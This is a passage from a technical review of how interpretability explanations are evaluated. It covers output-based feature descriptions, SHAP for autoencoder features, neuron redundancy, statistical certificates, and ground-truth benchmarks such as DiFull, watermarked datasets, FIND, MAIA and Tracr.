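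Researchers often cite this result as evidence that a description can predict a neuron's activation without identifying its effect. The correlation baseline complicates that interpretation, because it also selects neurons by what activates them, and it found neurons with effects. GPT-4's descriptions may have failed partly because they were inaccurate about which inputs activate the neurons. The lack of single-neuron effects is also weak evidence against any one description, since hundreds of other neurons can carry the same concept.

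The numbers are now dated, since they cover one old model and the first large set of automatic descriptions. Huang and colleagues also doubted that single neurons were the right thing to describe. Later work has mostly moved to sparse autoencoder features and groups of neurons, and has begun to base descriptions on a unit's effects as well as the inputs that activate it.

### Descriptions written from effects

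Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying the feature makes the model write about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

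They compared three sources of evidence for a description. MaxAct, the standard method, uses the inputs that activate the feature most. VocabProj uses the logit lens. TokenChange amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns the evidence from each method into a description. VocabProj and TokenChange need at most a hundredth of the computing that MaxAct needs, because they don't require searching a large collection of text.

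Each description then faced two tests:

- In the *input test*, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation.
- In the *output test*, as in *SAEExplainer*, a judge model uses the description to pick out the text written with the feature amplified. The other two sets of text come from amplifying random features, at strengths that change the model's next-token predictions by the same amount. Guessing gives 33 percent.

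MaxAct generally did better on the input test and the other two methods on the output test, often by a wide margin. Similarly, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that Paulo's group had earlier found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and a score based on intervention. However, for one set of features in GPT-2 small, all three methods passed the output test between 43 and 44 percent of the time.

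Combining the sources usually helped on both tests. In Gemma 2, the combinations beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent. For the GPT-2 features, giving the describing model both the activating sentences and the VocabProj tokens raised the pass rate on the input test from 44.4 to 59.6 percent. The pass rate on the output test rose from 44.1 to 47.2 percent, a gain within the margin of error.

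Oddly, evidence about effects helped more with predicting inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating word, and one is enough because the test takes the highest activation in each sentence. Part of the gain may therefore come from the length of the descriptions. Like other tests with generated inputs, the input test hardly penalizes descriptions that are too narrow.

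The researchers read 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions had similar meanings in 41 percent of pairs and complemented each other in 23 percent, as in the war example. In another 23 percent, the description based on effects was more general, and 13 percent had no clear relation.

Knowing a feature's effects can help find what activates it. Some features appear "dead" because nothing in the available text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues made prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress, and activated 62 percent of the apparently dead features in one group and 9 percent in another. But most of the successful prompts contained a single token after a start-of-text marker, which is unlike ordinary text.

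Knowing a unit's effects matters most for people who want to steer a model. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement on a steering benchmark after discarding features with low output scores. That improvement is relative to the scores the benchmark's creators published. The best filter raised Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

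A unit's effects also depend on context. Suppose the output is g = u × r, where r is 2 on one input and −2 on another. Raising u by 1 raises the first output by 2 and lowers the second by 2, so the average effect is zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites real cases in which steering pushed a model in the opposite direction to the one intended, and proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts. A description of a unit's effects therefore needs to state which inputs it covers, just as a description of what activates the unit does.

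### SHAP scores for features

Local attribution methods can score features instead of pixels or words. If each feature also has a good description, the result could be an explanation such as "the feature for disappointment made this review negative". *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether such scores match the effects of intervening on the features.

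The researchers ran movie reviews through GPT-2 Small and recorded the activations of 32,768 autoencoder features from one layer. They trained two *probes*, a linear classifier and a small neural network, to predict from these activations whether a review is positive. They then used SHAP and Integrated Gradients to divide each probe's output among the features, which gave each feature a score. They also steered 116 of the features in GPT-2 itself and measured how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed, using the autoencoder's unedited approximation as the baseline. The table shows how the scores, averaged over reviews, correlate with the measured effects.

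| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weights, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. SHAP was therefore modestly informative about which features mattered, but not about whether they made the model more positive or more negative. On the neural network probe, the attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much better than they did with the interventions. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right about effects.

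The study is less informative about SHAP than it appears. Xie and Al-Moubayed used SHAP to explain the probes but intervened on GPT-2, because they wanted to learn about the language model. SHAP values for a linear probe are exact, so a low correlation cannot mean that SHAP misrepresented the probe. The probe may rely on different features than GPT-2 uses to predict the next word.

The averaging causes another problem. For the linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature j is

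Φⱼ = wⱼ(āⱼ − μⱼ)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight, āⱼ is the feature's average activation in the test reviews, and μⱼ is its average in 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between the averages is mostly sampling noise, and so is its sign. It is no surprise that Φⱼ fails to predict direction while the weight wⱼ predicts it fairly well.

This also affects the study's comparison of local and averaged scores. For the linear probe, among features active in a given review, that review's SHAP values had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect, while the averaged values had a correlation of −0.31. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. But a loss of information would bring the correlation close to zero, and −0.31 is well below zero. The averaged value Φⱼ has the same sign for every review,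 so if that sign happened not to match the direction of the effect for a few common features, the mismatch would repeat throughout the test and could produce the negative correlation.

The local scores were far better on effect size (0.41 versus −0.27 for the linear probe) only when the researchers included inactive features. Ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, but the averaged scores had ranked many such features highly.

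A final test used sentences edited so that the cause of a change in sentiment was known. SHAP distinguished fairly well between random features and those whose activation had changed when the edit added a clause (an AUC of 0.79), but not when it deleted a word (0.52). After a deletion, the features for the missing word may no longer be active, which makes them hard for an attribution method to detect.

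### Different neurons can change the same answer

Even a well-controlled intervention does not show that the chosen units are the only ones that could have the effect. In an example from the company Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz followed up on this example by asking three smaller models similar questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", the model first has to identify Simba.

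For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. A set of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

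In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference by themselves. This happened more often when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between slight and strong after seeing some of the results. It would be wrong to call one of these subsets "the neurons that produce Simba", because another subset can also change the preference. Part of the effect was also not specific to Simba, since activations from an unrelated question considerably weakened the right answer too.

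If ablating a unit leaves the model's answer unchanged, the unit may still contribute to that answer in the intact model. Yavuz cites earlier studies in which other parts of a network took over after an ablation.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Most of these studies rest on a limited number of interventions, and researchers often watch the results come in before deciding when to stop. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for this situation. The method first requires a precise statement of what the experiment estimates:

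θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Y is a score between 0 and 1 for one intervention on one input, D is the distribution of inputs, and Π is the distribution of interventions. For the hair feature, Y could be 1 if the model mentions hair and 0 otherwise, D could be a set of story openings, and Π could be a range of steering strengths.

If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, the average score is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence and 2,000 tests, this margin is 0.030. The margin is not valid if someone checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks favorable. A simple interval that allows repeated checking has a margin of 0.070 at 2,000 tests. Asiaee also uses a version that accounts for how much the scores vary, which reduced the margin to about 0.005 in an experiment on GPT-2 Small. Scanning many features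 and reporting the best one requires a further correction.

The guarantee applies only to the stated D and Π. Asiaee tested a reduced image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped activations between images in both the original and the reduced network, then compared the two networks' predictions. When each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, the predictions agreed 99.0 percent of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90 percent. When the chance was 50 percent, the same networks agreed only 68.9 percent of the time.

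A certificate also does not show that an explanation is the only one or the right one. In the GPT-2 experiment, Asiaee altered the prompt and then restored the activations of selected attention heads, the components that move information between words. Restoring 3 heads recovered 96.4 percent of the original behavior, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2 percent. Both groups could be certified at 90 percent. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity reliably and identifying the causal structure, and offers the method only for estimation.

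### Whether an explanation needs effects

For some purposes, a description of a unit's inputs is enough. Someone who uses a feature to detect messages about weapons needs to know when it is active, not how it affects the model's reply. Requiring every description to predict effects would also penalize a correct description of an early feature whose influence passes through many later steps.

A description that predicts when a unit activates is not enough for someone who wants to change the model. Huang and colleagues point out that editing neurons based on such descriptions may have no effect. A high score on activations also cannot establish a claim such as "the model wrote 'war' because this feature detected a business dispute", because that claim is partly about what the feature causes.

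Passing separate tests of inputs and outputs is not quite enough to support such a claim either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured what their features do after open-ended prompts such as "I think", with activations held at artificial levels. The war feature normally activates in business text, at strengths that text produces, and could have a different effect there. A more direct test would ablate the feature in sentences about trade disputes and check whether this lowers the probability of "war" as the next word more than ablating other features active in the same sentences does.

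## What happens when the right answer is known in advance?

Most of the tests so far judge explanations indirectly, because nobody can look up the right explanation of an ordinary trained network. Some researchers therefore build the data, the network or the unit so that they know what a correct explanation has to contain, and then check whether a method finds it.

### Sentences from different documents

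Poerner and colleagues made *hybrid documents* by shuffling the sentences of a test set and joining them ten at a time. A network trained on ordinary documents then classified each hybrid. If it chose the topic "electronics", the word with the highest attribution for that topic should come from a post about electronics, and the attribution method scores a hit if it does. Unlike a deletion test, this test keeps the sentences grammatical.

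The experiments used networks of five designs, trained on newsgroup posts covering 20 topics and on Yelp reviews that were either positive or negative. The table gives the lowest and highest hit rates across the five designs.

| Method | Newsgroups | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 19–22% | 66–70% |
| Size of the gradient | 25–79% | 61–70% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 79–89% | 84–92% |
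| DeepLIFT | 78–89% | 85–94% |
| LIMSSE | 83–89% | 91–94% |

LIMSSE, Poerner and colleagues' own variant of LIME, runs the network on random fragments of one to six words and fits a linear model to the scores. Its hit rates are higher on Yelp than on newsgroups, but so are those of random words, so the difference does not mean that LIMSSE explains the Yelp networks better. For one network design, LIMSSE scored 94 percent on Yelp, against 69 for a random word, and 85 percent on newsgroups, against 20. In both cases it closed about 81 percent of the gap between guessing and a perfect score.

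The size of the gradient did no better on Yelp than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues suspect that it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, which matters a lot when there are only two classes.

The planted answer is only approximate. A positive review can contain a complaint, and a method that correctly picks the complaint as evidence for "negative" gets no hit. A method can also get a hit by picking an irrelevant word in the right sentence. Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, but think the comparisons between methods are still valid.

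In a second test, grammar determined the right answer. A network was given the beginning of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The most relevant word should be the subject, "link". When the network was right, LRP picked the subject 86 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the network's design. LIMSSE, the best method for hybrid documents, picked it only 62 to 67 percent of the time, about the same as always picking the word just before the verb, because its fragments are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject. A ranking of methods from one such test may therefore not hold for another.

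### Photographs that cannot affect the score

A network might use a sentence from the wrong document. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele removed this uncertainty for photographs by changing the network's connections.

They started from an existing test that puts four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and runs the grid through a classifier. For each class, the test measures

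localization = positive attribution on the right photograph / all positive attribution

A perfect heat map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. But if the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the network's score for the other breed, so a heat map that highlights both dogs could be correct even though it scores below 1.

In Rao and colleagues' version, called DiFull, each photograph goes through the network separately and has its own classifier at the end. The score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is certainly wrong. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so the test can detect methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

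Grad-CAM attributed the score to both copies because it weights each channel by the average gradient over the whole grid. Suppose a "dog" channel has activations of 8, 0, 0 and 8 in the four cells. The top-left dog score depends only on the top-left cell, so its gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25, so Grad-CAM's map is 2, 0, 0 and 2, and its localization score is 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that does not average the gradients, gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, and scores 1.

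RISE, which darkens random regions, also did poorly, because it credits a pixel in a disconnected photograph whenever that pixel happens to be visible together with the right dog.

The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored almost perfectly on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. But a good score proves little. Guided backpropagation's maps did not change when Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, and on the correct photograph it may still do little more than trace edges. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot test attributions within the correct cell.

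These gradient-based methods did badly on the original, connected grid when they were used to explain the whole network. Their positive scores fell outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it normally explains only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to the same late layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from having an easier task.

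### Networks that have to use a watermark

It is easier to add a feature to the training data than to make a network use it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset and models for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known, and concluded that certain methods are more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, counter that such networks may be able to predict the label from more than one feature. If the background of a picture already predicts the label perfectly, a network can ignore an added object that also predicts it.

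Zhou and colleagues checked this on a dataset of dogs and birds that Adebayo and colleagues built in 2020. Every background matched its class, and the intended answer was that the network relied on the background alone. But when Zhou's group trained a network on the dataset, it could classify accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both together, so the intended answer was unjustified.

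In their own method, they take photographs of two bird species and replace the labels with coin flips, so that the birds no longer carry any information about the label. Then they alter part of every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that classifies new photographs accurately must be using the alteration. More generally, if they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r).

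The right answer has to include every place where an alteration could appear. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can recognize a negative photograph by its empty top edge. A heat map that highlights that empty edge would be correct.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, added noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 percent of the networks reached an accuracy above 95 percent. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered region:

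share = sum of |scores| in the region / sum of |scores| in the whole image

None of the five methods tested came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69 percent for regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the image. A map that spread its scores evenly, regardless of the network, would have reached 40 percent. Heat maps were also often worse at showing that a network had relied on the absence of a watermark than on its presence.

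These results may make the attribution methods look somewhat worse than they are, because a network can need pixels outside the altered region for comparison. Suppose each photograph has two equally bright patches, their brightness varies between photographs, and the alteration adds 2 to the left patch of positive photographs. The left patch minus the right patch is then 2 for positive photographs and 0 for the others, which identifies the label perfectly. The left patch alone does not, so the network also needs the unaltered right patch. This problem could affect the changes of brightness and hue, but it hardly applies to a watermark, which a network can recognize without its surroundings.

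When the labels keep some connection with the birds, the right answer becomes a range. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is always right. Accuracy is then at most 80 percent with the birds alone, 100 percent with the watermark alone and 50 percent with guessing. By the Shapley rule, the watermark adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second, an average of at least 35. The birds add at most 30 points if they come first and none if they come second, an average of at most 15. The watermark should therefore get at least 70 percent of the credit, or in general a share of at least 1.5 − r.

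As expected, SHAP's share for the watermark clearly fell as r rose, but its shares for the other alterations did not. Although SHAP approximates Shapley values, its shares need not match the range exactly, because the range comes from dividing up the network's accuracy over a dataset, while SHAP divides up the network's output for one photograph.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in reviews labeled positive and with "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached more than 97 percent accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. They had *attention weights*, which determine how much each position in a sentence contributes to the result and which people sometimes read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words and received 8.6 percent of the attention, or 10.3 percent on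 average over 11 training runs. The networks had already mixed information from neighboring words before applying these weights, so attention to another word could still have carried information about an article, which is also a reason not to read attention weights as scores for words.

Networks that first select a few words and then classify the review from those words alone did much better, nearly always selecting the informative articles. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only one half of each review, some networks also selected the uninformative articles in the other half.

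### A known function can have several correct attributions

Fully artificial data gives researchers more control. *FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers know exactly which pixels belong to each part, and they can remove the beak from the bird itself instead of covering part of a photograph with a black square.

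*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and treats the shape's pixels as the right answer. The backgrounds do not predict the class, so a heat map that highlights them is probably wrong. But a network may need only one corner to recognize a triangle. A heat map that highlights just that corner could then be more faithful than one that covers the whole shape.

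In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) make the more general objection that a planted answer assumes the network did not learn to use the irrelevant object. If the network did learn to use it, a faithful heat map gets a bad score, and a map that shows what the network should have learned gets a good one. Zhou and colleagues' accuracy limit partly answers this objection because it rules out networks that ignore the planted feature. It does not show exactly how a network uses the feature.

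*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids training by pairing artificial data with networks that have hand-set weights, so the function each network computes is known exactly. But knowing the function does not always determine a single correct attribution, since Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same output differently among the inputs. Each is correct by its own rules, so a benchmark has to choose one or accept either.

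Benchmarks from 2026 involve the same choice. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution methods on data with 20 features, most of them pure noise. For the nonlinear datasets, it multiplies each feature by the gradient of the function that generated the labels and takes the result as the right answer. This favors methods that use the same formula, and the paper's own method is a version of gradient times input. Where the true score levels off as a feature increases, the gradient is zero and so is the "right" attribution, so the benchmark would count a complete method's answer as wrong.

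The known answer also describes the function behind the data, while the methods explain a network trained on that data. The networks misclassified about 8 to 16 percent of the test examples. *AGOP-IxG* leaves out those examples, which helps, but a network can classify an example correctly without using the function behind the data.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead defines importance through interventions on parts of the input. If each intervention removes one part, Shapley values can count as wrong, as they would for the photograph of a dog beside a car, even though they correctly measure something else. The clearest failures in planted tests are therefore results that are wrong under any reasonable definition of importance, such as when Grad-CAM gives credit to a disconnected photograph.

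### Functions with known descriptions

For explanations of units, the planted answer must be a rule that holds across inputs. Output units come with class names, but hidden units do not. Early collections of artificial units were small, and OpenAI's 2023 project used only 19 synthetic neuron puzzles. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions for testing methods that write descriptions. The methods can run each function on inputs but cannot see its code.

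The functions come in several kinds:

- *Numeric functions* include straight lines, waves and combinations of these. Some have added noise or an interval where the rule breaks down, and others are small neural networks trained to imitate a formula.
- *String functions* change text, for example by reversing a word and replacing a letter.
- *Entity functions* imitate a neuron that responds to a concept such as "road transport", or to either of two unrelated concepts.
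- *Relation functions* return facts, such as a country's capital, sometimes with an exception for one region.

Schwettmann and colleagues mainly tested an agent, a language model that chooses its own inputs, looks at the outputs and revises its hypothesis. They compared it with a model that saw only ten fixed examples, and with an agent that started from those examples. The table shows GPT-4's success rates.

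| Function and form of answer | Agent | Fixed examples | Agent with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric, as code | 33% | – | – |
| String, as code | 23% | – | – |
| String, in words | 82% | – | – |
| Entity, in words | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relation, in words | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. That figure depends heavily on how they score an answer. On the same string functions, GPT-4 succeeded 23 percent of the time when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly, but 82 percent of the time when another language model only had to use GPT-4's description to pick the right input-output pair from three, where guessing would succeed 33 percent of the time.

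The agent struggled with entity functions mainly because it searched poorly. It tended to try common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function that responds to *The New York Times* or to spiders. The fixed examples included two inputs related to the concept, and they raised the success rate from 56 to 89 percent. Once the agent had these examples, further experiments didn't improve its results on entity functions, but they did on relations. The examples were a generous hint, because people had written them for each concept. For a real unit, top-activating examples have to take their place, and those can all come from one part of the unit's behavior.

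GPT-4 also misread its own results. One numeric function stays near 9.7 until it drops steeply around x = 6. GPT-4 measured 9.7 at x = 0 and 3.81 at x = 6, but its final description placed the drop between −6 and 0.

### Exceptions that barely lower the score

Schwettmann and colleagues found that language models often described a function's overall behavior but missed local details, such as a small region where the rule changes. Such omissions do not always lower the study's success scores much.

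Suppose a function returns |x| for values from −128 to 128, except between 0 and 10, where it returns 64. An answer counts as successful if its average squared error is less than a tenth of the function's average squared output. The answer "|x|" ignores the exception but still passes, because its error is only about 2 percent of the average squared output. The agents also had to look for such intervals and report them, but an agent that missed this one could still meet the error limit.

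Similarly, the test for a country-to-capital function with an exception for South America has ten questions, and only two concern the exception. The description "gives a country's capital" could be enough to answer the other eight correctly.

The same applies to functions with two meanings. Suppose a function responds to winter sports or plants, and half the test words come from each. A judge given a description that mentions only plants will get the plant questions right and, by guessing, a third of the others, for an expected score of about 67 percent. Calling the dog-or-car unit a dog detector leaves out half the answer in the same way, but here the benchmark's builders know which half is missing and could score each half separately.

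Even the planted answers are not exact. The entity functions use a language model, Vicuna-13B, to rate how strongly a word relates to the concept. For "road transport", it gave "car" 0.98 but "bicycle" only 0.41, although bicycles are also road transport. Across the 140 single concepts, related words averaged 0.85 and unrelated ones 0.08. The label describes the function well, but a more detailed label could describe it better.

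### Synthetic neurons and compiled transformers

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to images. Its agent, MAIA, uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to find the photographs that activate a unit most, generate new images and edit existing ones. To test whether a unit responds to bow ties, for example, MAIA can replace the bow tie in a photograph and check whether the activation changes.

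MAIA was tested on 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions were known in advance. Each neuron was built from a program that finds objects matching a phrase, and its activation is the program's confidence that the object is present. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

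Human judges saw the true label and two descriptions, and picked the one that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73 percent of trials and to human experts' in 53 percent. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 percent. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so these percentages do not all cover the same set of neurons.

MAIA did better than MILAN, which wrote its descriptions from top examples without experiments, but the comparison does not show how often MAIA recovered the whole rule. A judge could prefer "trains" to "metal objects" even though both descriptions leave out the instruments.

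Synthetic neurons are also easier than real ones in some ways. Rott Shaham and colleagues included only concepts that their program could find in an image, so the concepts were simple. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran a version of MAIA with a newer model on 100 real units in each of two image networks, about 10 units in one network and 20 in the other had no description after the first attempt. Some of these may have been software failures, but every synthetic neuron at least has a correct description to find.

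These neurons also do not feed into later layers, so researchers can use them to test a description of what activates a unit but not a description of how the unit affects an output.

Compiled transformers can test both. A compiler called Tracr, released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the purpose of each part is known from the program. For example, a program can calculate what fraction of the letters so far are "x". On the text "x a x x", the corresponding unit has activations of 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. Describing this unit as detecting "the letter x" would be wrong, because its activation at the "a" in "x x x a" is still 0.75, although the description fits the texts that activate it most strongly, which are made up entirely of x's. A test with this unit can measure exactly how wrong this description is, and changing the unit's activation shows whether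 a method also describes its effect correctly.

Weights from a compiler are much tidier than weights from training, so InterpBench, a collection from 2024, trains transformers to carry out known algorithms in designated parts. It is mainly meant to test methods that find which parts of a network perform a task, rather than methods that describe single units in words.

### Units without a short description

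Planted features are usually cleaner than learned ones, which is a problem for testing both kinds of explanation. For local attributions, however, researchers can check whether an ordinary network uses the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues did this by measuring accuracy, and researchers can also remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. A heat map can also always represent the right answer, because it needs only one score per pixel, however complicated the network is. Choosing a definition and a baseline determines those scores.

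A short text description may be unable to express the full answer, even when it is known. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of 50 independent patterns that all vary by the same amount. A perfect description of one pattern has a correlation of √(1/50), or 0.14, with the activation. Describing five patterns raises the correlation to 0.32, and reaching 0.9 requires describing 41. No single phrase can describe this unit accurately. A method that always produces one confident phrase could do very well on planted units with one or two concepts and still be misleading about this one.

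It is not clear how many hidden units in a trained network can be described briefly, and the answer probably depends on whether they are neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Success on planted units shows only that a method can find a short description when one exists. A harder benchmark would include units with dozens of weak causes and count a confident short description of such a unit as an error.
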